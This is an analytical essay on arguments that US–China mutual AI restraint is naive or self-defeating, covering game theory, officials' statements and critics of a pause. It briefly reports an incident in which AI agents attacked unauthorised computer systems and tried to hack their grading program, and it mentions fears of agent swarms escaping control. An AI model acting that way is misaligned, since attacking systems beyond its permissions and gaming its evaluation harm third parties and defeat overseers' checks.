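# Arguments that US–China mutual AI restraint is naive or self-defeating

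## What mutual restraint would mean and the case against it

Under mutual AI restraint, the United States and China would each limit some part of their AI development on condition that the other does the same. Supporters worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They argue that two governments racing each other will build such systems before anyone knows how to control them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) draws a parallel with the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a rapid move to détente through AI arms control.

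Critics answer that such a deal would be naive, self-defeating, or both. It would be naive if Chinese leaders would sign it and then break it. It would be self-defeating if it would leave the United States and its allies worse off even if both sides kept it, for instance by shrinking an American lead that democracies need. Evidence that China would cheat does not support this second charge, and even a perfect inspection system would not answer it.

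Both charges also differ from the objection to unilateral restraint, where one country limits itself whatever the other does. The online essay *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the premise that no other country can yet produce a frontier model.

### Kinds of restraint, from talks to a pause

Talks require little beyond officials' time. Neither government has to stop building anything, and either can walk out. Hawks can support talks too. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) recommended that America tell Beijing it will out-compete China commercially and militarily, while staying open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence. He thought a deal might be possible if each side could adequately verify that the other was keeping it.

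An incident hotline requires slightly more of the two governments. Each would use it to warn the other of an AI accident, such as a group of AI agents escaping its developer's control and attacking computers abroad. The White House took steps to set one up with China in September 2026. If one government cheats by not reporting an accident, the other is no worse off than it would be without the hotline, unless it had relaxed its own monitoring.

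Limits on particular uses bar a state from doing certain things with AI but leave it free to build what it likes. One example is a promise to keep humans in charge of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. A state could secretly break that promise, but doing so would not make its models more capable.

Caps limit development itself. They may apply to compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models), the size of a training run, or the research that AI systems do on their own successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed a cap of this last sort. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his "Plan A" as a verified US–China deal that would forbid rapid, automated acceleration of AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. The deal would also require frontier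 training centres to publish what they do, including their architectures and training methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

A pause, a temporary halt to making frontier AI more capable, is the strongest form of restraint at issue.

An objection to one of these arrangements may not apply to the others. One objection is diffusion, the spread of methods and know-how from the leading country to the one behind. This is a serious worry about Kokotajlo's publication rule, which would reveal American training methods to Chinese engineers, but hardly a worry about a hotline. Similarly, anyone who wants to ban particular uses has to answer the objection that no inspector can tell from the outside what a model is for. Someone who wants to cap compute may be able to avoid that objection, provided that the cap counts hardware regardless of its use.

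### Amodei's September 2026 essay

The dispute became prominent in politics after Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. It argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. By that evening, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly backed him, according to the timeline in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). President Trump responded with many posts about who wins, which *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) applauded. China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026).

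*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) recalls that in January Amodei held that slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also thought a slowdown had become more useful than it was in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about misbehaviour. Now, he believed,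 even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could verify that the companies were keeping their commitments. Anthropic committed to do this immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Only the third step involves mutual restraint between rival countries. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, and his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier,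 Part 2* (2026), called a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* If that lead were nine months, they could spend up to nine months on safety. Because a wider lead would allow more time for safety, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He predicted that these measures, if executed well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).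 In the same essay, he acknowledged that pacing AI development globally will need China's cooperation.

Those two aims conflict. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington use the threat of restrictions to secure a deal binding on both countries. Amodei wants to maintain chip restrictions while pursuing coordination. His plan is weak here because a restriction that Washington does not intend to trade away may not persuade China to negotiate, an objection open to both Chinese critics and American hawks.

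### Dodge and Hochberg's case against any deal

The fullest hawkish statement, Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), appeared two months before Amodei's essay. They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank where Michaela Dodge is a research scholar. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Dodge and Hochberg first argue that American and Chinese goals for the world order are at odds, that AI is a means to power over that order, and that a treaty on AI will not resolve the underlying conflict.

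They give two reasons why Beijing nonetheless favours AI arms control. The first is that Chinese leaders intend to cheat and know that only China would. American courts and agencies would largely make American firms obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese firms did not. The second is that China is behind, above all in foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products rest) and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down and it did not.

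This second reason depends on the first more than Dodge and Hochberg admit. If both countries really froze, the one behind would stay behind, which is the outcome Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse. Being behind makes a treaty attractive only if the treaty binds the two sides unequally. This could happen through cheating, but also through the design of the limit, even if both sides comply. Under a ceiling on capability, the leader stops at the ceiling while the follower can lawfully keep advancing towards it. A deal that slowed both countries' rate of progress would have much less of this effect, or none.

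Dodge and Hochberg then argue that AI does not fit the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control. An inspector can count missiles, but AI is a general-purpose capability, and the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could count. States compete over computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity, and none of these, they say, is suited to inspections or ceilings.

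They want Washington to deny China the inputs instead. Western and allied countries largely control lithography machines, chip designs and advanced packaging, so the United States can act without Beijing's consent. They say it should block hardware, cloud access, software and the movement of skilled people. They concede that current controls leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. They also accept that the advantage will fade, citing estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years.

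The claim that officials can track chips well enough to keep them out of China is in tension with the claim that nobody could count chips for a treaty, but both can be true because a treaty requires a higher standard of proof. A leaky embargo still slows its target, whereas a leaky treaty may slow only the side that keeps it. Officials can also enforce an embargo from outside China by watching exporters, but to verify a treaty they would have to establish what is running inside the country. Dodge and Hochberg's argument depends on this difference, but they do not spell it out.

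The history that critics of restraint cite only partly supports their case. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew it but lacked the will to act, so the failure was in enforcement rather than detection. Critics also say that the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had an extremely poor record of compliance, while American institutions ruled out cheating at home. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which spread nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use, sometimes contributed to weapons programmes. That is a fair warning about Beijing's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which would share technology, but it has little bearing on a cap that involves no sharing.

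In a closing note, the two disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote their section on the current state of play, with their edits, and that the section's ideas and structure came from one author's conversation with the model. That section contains the count-and-cap argument, the argument about verification and the case for chip denial. The claims about cheating and about China being behind come earlier. Claude's role doesn't make the arguments worse, but the section needed firmer editing. The section faults both governments' July 2025 plans for treating AI as a countable weapon, but then describes an American government trying to win an economic and technological race and mentions no American proposal to count or cap anything.

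### Four claims and the facts they need

The case against mutual restraint comes down to four claims: countries benefit from cheating, they use talks to gain time, restraint gives power to an authoritarian state, and compliance cannot be verified. Each claim depends on certain facts being true.

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance that one party to an agreement makes to gain a lead before the other can respond. Cheating is worthwhile if the party gains more from a breakout than it loses once the other side finds out. That depends on how much a hidden project could add in a month compared with the response window, the time a country has to detect the breakout and act before the advantage becomes decisive. It also depends on whether the injured party is willing to act, as the Versailles example illustrates. The contrast between American and Chinese law shows which country could cheat more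 easily, but not that it would benefit from doing so.

Talks would give China time to catch up only if the United States gave something up during them and China did not. Washington might loosen its chip controls as a gesture, or American companies might hold back a training run in the hope of a deal. If laboratories on both sides keep building while negotiators meet, neither side gains time. The claim therefore depends on what each side does during the talks, and on whether China then closes the gap faster than it would have otherwise.

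The claim about power holds only if a lead in AI models turns into power over other states, restraint shrinks or reverses that lead, and the Chinese government is ready to exploit the result. Anthropic defends a strong version of the claim. In a May 2026 policy paper, it argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for it. Amodei adds in his essay that a China in front could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The claim is strongest if AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in models turns into power. A better model does not manufacture drones or supply the energy and minerals for them, and a lead on a benchmark may vanish with the next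 release. He rightly asks what one side could do to the other because of the gap, and for how long.

Compliance cannot be checked if a state could continue the forbidden work without leaving traces that its rival can find in time. Inspectors do not need to catch every breach, but they must catch those large enough to matter, early enough for a response to work. Whether they can do so will therefore differ between a ban on some military use and a cap on very large training runs. Engineers have proposed ways to check compliance with such a cap, ranging from counting chips to monitoring data centres.

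### The game behind the argument

Much of the disagreement comes from how people think each government would rank four outcomes. Both countries could hold back (mutual restraint) or both could race (a mutual race). A government could also race while the other keeps the bargain (racing alone), or keep the bargain while the other races (restraining alone). Almost everyone ranks restraining alone last. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a long explainer for general readers, accordingly uses game theory to explain why a unilateral slowdown fails before covering ways to verify a joint one. The order of the other three outcomes determines which game the two countries are in.

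| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Racing alone |
| Second | Mutual restraint | Racing alone | Mutual race |
| Third | Mutual race | Mutual race | Mutual restraint |
| Worst | Restraining alone | Restraining alone | Restraining alone |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Each prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and a mutual race to being the only one to hold back. Both therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

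A stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare. In the AI version, each country prefers to match its rival, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to hold back. If mutual restraint scores 4, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 1, and *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice once *p* passes one half. If restraining alone would be a catastrophe and scores −10 instead of 1, *p* must exceed twelve in thirteen, or about 92 per cent. The fear of handing power to an authoritarian state can therefore defeat a deal even when both governments would like one.

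In a Deadlock game, the two sides have nothing to negotiate because both prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. They would still prefer to race even if each knew exactly what the other intended.

Verification can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the scores are the same as before, but the rival catches a cheat in time with probability *q* and starts racing as well. The cheat then expects 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* points. Once *q* exceeds one half, this is less than the 3 points for mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A larger prize requires more reliable inspection. If racing alone wins a decisive strategic advantage worth, say, 10 points instead of 4, *q* has to exceed seven eighths.

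The ranking depends just as much on how dangerous the technology is. Beall told Congress that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". If he is right, racing alone is no longer the best outcome, because a country that loses control of its own AI suffers along with everyone else. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt even without inspectors. If AI stays under its builder's control, racing alone remains the top-ranked outcome.

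The two governments may also rank the outcomes differently. Dodge and Hochberg think China would join a deal only to the extent that it expected a comparative advantage, and that America does better by racing while depriving China of chips. If America has those preferences, it is in deadlock and should refuse a deal even with a partner it trusted completely. Yet much of their paper explains why China cannot be trusted, which is the reason to refuse in a prisoner's dilemma. A critic can hold both views, but they call for different answers. Good enough inspection would address the distrust, but someone with deadlock preferences would have to see the race as more dangerous, or the American lead as less valuable, before any treaty looked worth signing.

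## What American officials have said about winning the AI race

Whether America is in deadlock depends on what its government wants, and its officials' public statements are the most direct evidence of that. Speeches and plans show the government's stated aims and the promises a president would find awkward to break, but not what he would accept in a negotiation. Officials tailor their words to their audience, and governments sometimes trade away things they once called essential.

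### Vance's speech in Paris

In February 2025, Vice President Vance told leaders at an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He aimed much of the speech at European regulators. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

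JD Vance's best-known line about authoritarian states is that partnering with them means chaining your nation to "an authoritarian master". He was warning against buying their subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, not discussing arms control.

At the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and said that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. If "we" held ourselves back on AI, he said, the whole project that Lafayette and the American Founders began would suffer. He also said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". On this view, the danger of AI depends on who holds it. The sabre comparison covers misuse by a hostile state but not AI that acts against its owner's wishes, which is what the people calling for a slowdown fear.

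He was also describing a country that holds back alone. He did so again later, when he warned that if America paused to work on safety, we could all end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). In both remarks he argues against unilateral restraint and doesn't address a pause that China also keeps.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published under the heading "Winning the Race", is the fullest official text. Its introduction is signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In a statement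 quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), Sacks said America must win "to remain the leading economic and military power".

The three also promised new materials, new medicines, new forms of education and the deciphering of ancient scrolls. These are good reasons to develop AI but weak reasons to race, because a new drug cures American patients whether or not a Chinese laboratory has a better model. Only the standards, the market share and the military advantage depend on being ahead, so the case against a deal that would slow both countries has to rest on those, and on any delay the deal would cause to the other benefits.

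Even that delay may be smaller than the rhetoric suggests. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House wrote that the bottleneck today is slow adoption, especially in large organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models. It gave healthcare as an example. Hospitals could keep adopting existing models under a cap on frontier training.

The plan is unclear about when the race would end, and its introduction names no event that would count as victory. The introduction compares the AI race to the space race, which America won by landing on the Moon. But it opens with a quotation from Trump, who wants the country to "achieve and maintain" unchallenged technological dominance, which would require continuing effort every year.

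For the White House, leading meant more than having the best model. It also wanted companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because these could become global standards. The government's summary page for *America's AI Action Plan* also promises to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The two aims are hard to combine, since Chinese engineers can download the models too. They make more sense if winning means that most of the world builds on American technology. Two weeks later in South Korea, Kratsios (2025) described the plan's aim as staying the leader and becoming the "global partner of choice" in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*. He dropped the talk of dominance, presumably because he was addressing potential customers. Restraint that limited only the size of training runs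 could leave this commercial contest largely unaffected.

Some items in the plan would even help a negotiator. The White House called for research on how to control AI systems, a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The United States would need that intelligence to know whether China was keeping a deal.

### Opposition to international rules

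Washington and Beijing already disagreed about who should write the rules for AI. In April 2025, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), found that the two governments' policy statements conflicted on the role of the United Nations. The Action Plan then made countering Chinese influence in international bodies an American objective. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* quotes the plan's complaints about "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and takes them as a sign that the regulations annoyed the administration more than Chinese influence did. In November 2025, as Xi Jinping promoted his proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, Asharq Al-Awsat's *China's Xi Pushes for Global AI Body at APEC* (2025) reported that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate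 AI through international bodies.

This record does not show what the US government thinks of a deal with China alone. In a body with many members, China can recruit allies and the United States can be outvoted, whereas a treaty between two governments contains only what both accept. An administration could strongly dislike multilateral bodies and still sign a bilateral treaty, as American presidents did with Moscow during the Cold War.

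### Replies to the slowdown calls of September 2026

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked the president whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was milder the same day, saying he wanted some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but none that would sacrifice the American edge over China.

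A day later Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a phone call broadcast to a conference, that the alarm was "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, instead suspected Amodei's proposal of "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that hobble newer rivals. These suspicions conflict, since the same rules could hardly both ruin the leading laboratories and entrench them. Either might be right, but neither is evidence of how dangerous the models are.

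Sacks made a better point when he said that companies frightened by their unreleased models could stop building them, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". One company can stop on its own, but it is less clear that several competitors can do so together without permission, which is why Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Sacks's advice is also hard to reconcile with the president's position. By Stanciuc's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models with which America is racing China. If all three had followed the advice, America would have slowed down with no commitment from Beijing, so it reads more like a challenge to the companies' sincerity than a policy.

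According to the Associated Press summary in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Trump's main reason for refusing was that slowing down would help China catch up. This is a serious objection to a unilateral slowdown, but a much weaker one to a deal that slowed both countries equally.

### Trump in Shenzhen

Trump came closer to ruling out an agreement on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful managing. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), he then said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI in general.

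Sources disagree on one word of this quotation. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead of "globalist regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), in Turkish, supports "globalist". Trump rejected strict rules of any origin if he said "robust", but world bodies if he said "globalist". Under either reading, the rest of the sentence is broad enough to cover a treaty with China, since a cap on AI development is a way of controlling it.

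But China's foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence" at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministry described no mechanism for this, and it had an interest in making him sound cooperative. Still, read together, the two accounts most naturally mean that he rejects international control of AI but will talk to Xi about the technology.

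### Why a lead is supposed to make AI safer

In Ireland, Trump also said that winning would help to address the risks of AI. He did not explain how, but Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre suggests one possible reason, which is that a dangerous tool is safer in American hands. A leading country might also set the safety standards that others adopt.

Amodei's argument, that a lead gives democracies time to work on safety, is a third answer and the most persuasive of the three. But it works only if they use the time that way, and a nine-month lead produces no safety research if American laboratories use all nine months to get further ahead. Amodei treats the lead as time to use, whereas the administration treats it as something to preserve, and none of the statements above includes a figure for how large the lead must be before any of it can be used.

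Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, went further when he ordered AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hegseth at least acknowledged that moving fast carries risks. He also came closer than the other officials to stating deadlock preferences, though he too was comparing fast with slow for America, not a mutual race with a mutual slowdown.

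### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, think it is a mistake to see AI competition as a race. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint because both countries can always add another capability. A temporary lead brings only temporary benefits, so winning for good would require using the lead to disable the rival permanently. America would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. Arbel and Tokson write that if officials mean this, they should say so and let the public debate it.

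Arbel and Tokson's argument depends on leads being short, and they have good evidence that leads in AI software are. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. But competitors could see that the approach was successful, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Companies can also train a model on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When ideas spread this easily, Arbel and Tokson argue, speeding up American AI development also speeds up China's.

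Arbel and Tokson are less convincing about AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let the follower catch up once its own systems also begin improving themselves. But if capability doubled every three months in both countries and China started six months late, China would stay two doublings behind, with a quarter of America's capability, for as long as the doubling lasted. Arbel and Tokson concede that exponential growth would change their conclusion. That concession has become more important since they wrote in May 2026, because Amodei later reported that AI systems were markedly speeding up the building of their successors.

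Even without self-improving AI, a hawk can make a good case that a lead can deter attacks as well as enable conquest. A government that expects to lose a war is less likely to start one, so a lasting lead can deter war for decades without anyone using it. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip lithography have lasted that long. They reply that those leads rest on factories, capital and hard-won manufacturing skill, whereas AI advances spread through papers, products and recruitment. The hawk can answer that frontier AI runs on chips made with that lithography. I think this defeats the claim that dominance makes sense only as a step toward subjugating others, though it leaves open how long an AI lead would last.

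Deterring China by keeping a lead also carries a risk. Chinese leaders cannot be sure that America will never use a lead large enough to disarm them, and Arbel and Tokson warn that a country in that position might strike first with the weapons it already has. The hawk's answer also weakens the case against restraint, because if a lead deters China simply by existing, a deal that slowed both countries equally would preserve the deterrent. A hawk who still refuses such a deal must fear that China would cheat, or hope for a much larger lead later.

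### What the administration did

A week after Trump's remarks in Ireland, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more transparency between the two countries, ABC News reported. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and China had not yet said whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

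The administration had also been willing to stop American models. In June 2026, Garekar recounts, it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because there was no law on AI safety. Officials who believed that every week of the race was decisive would have been reluctant to do this.

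Neither episode amounts to mutual restraint, because an alert system doesn't limit anyone's development, and the ban was short, domestic and confined to two products. But together they show that the administration treats some AI risks as real and some of those as shared with China, so the word "hoax" does not fully describe its position.

### Whether talk of victory costs trust

A Chinese official who receives an American offer of restraint has to judge whether America would honour it. If the same government has promised its voters unchallenged dominance, the offer may look like a trick to slow China down. In the stag hunt as first scored, China races if it puts the chance of American restraint below one half. Rhetoric that lowered its estimate from 60 to 40 per cent would therefore be enough to make it race, even if the offer were sincere.

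Arbel and Tokson describe a wider version of this as a security dilemma, in which each state sees the other's defensive measures as threats and responds in kind. They suggest that talk of a race can create one. They argue for this effect but do not measure it, and it would be hard to separate from the effects of chip controls and military spending. Chinese planners who have lost access to Nvidia's best chips can infer that Washington wants to stay ahead, even if no American official says so.

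The events of 2026 do not isolate the effect of this rhetoric either. Both governments agreed to continue their dialogue a week after Trump's remarks in Ireland, and Xi was still calling for coordination on AI safety in November. The rhetoric did not stop them talking, but talking requires little trust, and China might have accepted a more demanding proposal from a government that spoke differently. The rhetoric could even help. A president who has called the danger a hoax would suffer politically for proposing a cap, and Beijing might take the offer more seriously for that reason.

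## Objections that treat a mutual pause as a one-sided one

Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI development was that China would catch up, and columnists and think tanks often give the same reason. Some critics argue that China would continue even after signing a deal. Others describe what would happen if America stopped alone, although the proposal is for both countries to stop.

### Alexander's dialogue

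Scott Alexander mocked the second group in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten no later than 26 March 2026. In his dialogue, a Supporter proposes that America and China negotiate a pause that each could check and enforce. An Opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses unilaterally, ignoring the Supporter's attempts to guess his real worry and answer it. The Supporter says that China might refuse, but has more reason to agree because it is behind. He says that China might cheat, but that each country could monitor the other's data centres, less intrusively than in past nuclear monitoring. He adds that the public would keep today's chatbots, because both countries would stop only the training of new models.

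Alexander then has the Supporter quote three real advocates. The activist group PauseAI wants a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a pause, writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute, is a draft treaty. The Supporter concludes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and that anyone who thinks otherwise should name the people who do.

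Some of Alexander's readers called this invented opponent a straw man, and an invented example can't show what real critics argue. The published articles below can show that real critics make this mistake, but they are only a selection, so they can't show how often it happens.

### What critics were answering

In the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*, foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns argues against an agreement that both countries would sign, so he does not mistake a mutual pause for a one-sided one. He names no particular proposal. He was probably writing in 2023 or 2024, because he mentions China's spy balloons, which became news in February 2023, puts the arrival of nuclear weapons "nearly eight decades ago", and refers to "the Trump administration" without specifying which term.

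Durns assumes that China would sign and then cheat. He cites what he considers Beijing's lies, on subjects from COVID-19 to carbon emissions, and the Soviet Union's violations of several arms agreements, which American officials who had backed those agreements were reluctant to admit were failing. He also doubts that Washington would catch a violation, because China broke up much of America's spy network in the country about fifteen years earlier. This is a real argument against mutual restraint, but a shortage of spies matters less if a treaty lets inspectors in, and Durns does not consider how well inspections would work.

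James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, rejected a mutual deal for another reason. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he responded to *AI 2040*, the essay containing Kokotajlo's Plan A. He thought a US–China deal to delay superintelligence was so absurd a premise that it discredited the whole scenario. This is a prediction that no deal will happen, and it gives America no reason to turn one down if China offers it.

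Leavy's UnHerd article is about one-sided restraint. He thinks a country can win the AI race by making the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. Amodei wants models to be tested before release and their owners to be able to withdraw faulty ones, but nobody can withdraw a model that the public has already downloaded. China leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. Leavy's argument assumes that Chinese laboratories keep releasing models while American ones hold back. That is a fair reading of the first two steps of Amodei's plan, which bind only companies in democratic countries. Under a joint deal, however, the same rules would hurt China more, because it has more open-weight users to lose.

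Daniel Castro also argues against one-sided restraint in an essay summarised in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), published by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Castro treats a ban as a restriction America would impose on itself, breaking with its tradition of free inquiry, and warns that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. A nation can fall behind in this way only if some other nation does not restrict inquiry too.

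The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) switches from mutual to one-sided restraint within a sentence. It quotes Amodei's call for "cooperation with China" on global pacing, then says this "would mean ceding the American edge" without explaining how. It could have argued that China would cheat, or that a ceiling on capability would let China catch up while complying. Without some such argument, it treats a proposal for two countries as if only one would slow down. The editorial also endorses Sacks's advice that worried companies should just stop, which would itself be a one-sided slowdown, but ends by telling the same companies to "shut up and code".

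*Stop the AI Pause* (AEI, 2023), by three members of a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, also treats a mutual pause as a one-sided one. Responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause, it accuses "advocates of a unilateral halt" of overlooking the damage to America's advantages. The next sentence cites the Soviet Union's breach of the treaty against biological weapons. That treaty bound both sides, so the example supports an argument about cheating, which the paper never makes.

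A June 2026 Washington Times article discussed a forum on international AI cooperation that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted with two Chinese experts. The writer objected that Chinese institutions were speeding up AI development while Chinese experts warned Americans against it, and concluded that American "hesitation" helps China. But Anthropic also builds frontier models while warning about them, and neither case shows what developers would do under an agreement that bound them all.

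AEI's reply to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025, is harder to classify. The signatories wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. They did not single out any country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes AEI's Pethokoukis, who replied that this would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The paper describes Pethokoukis's target as a "unilateral moratorium", but "unilateral" does not appear in the quotation. Pethokoukis may have thought that the ban would bind only America, or that China would ignore a worldwide one.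 Wu's plans fit either reading, since he made them when no agreement restricted him.

Alexander is right that some critics confuse mutual restraint with one-sided restraint, but several of these hawks do not. Hal Brands, also of AEI, argues in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if America is considering a slowdown, it must get serious about securing the same from China.

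### When secret cheating makes the two the same

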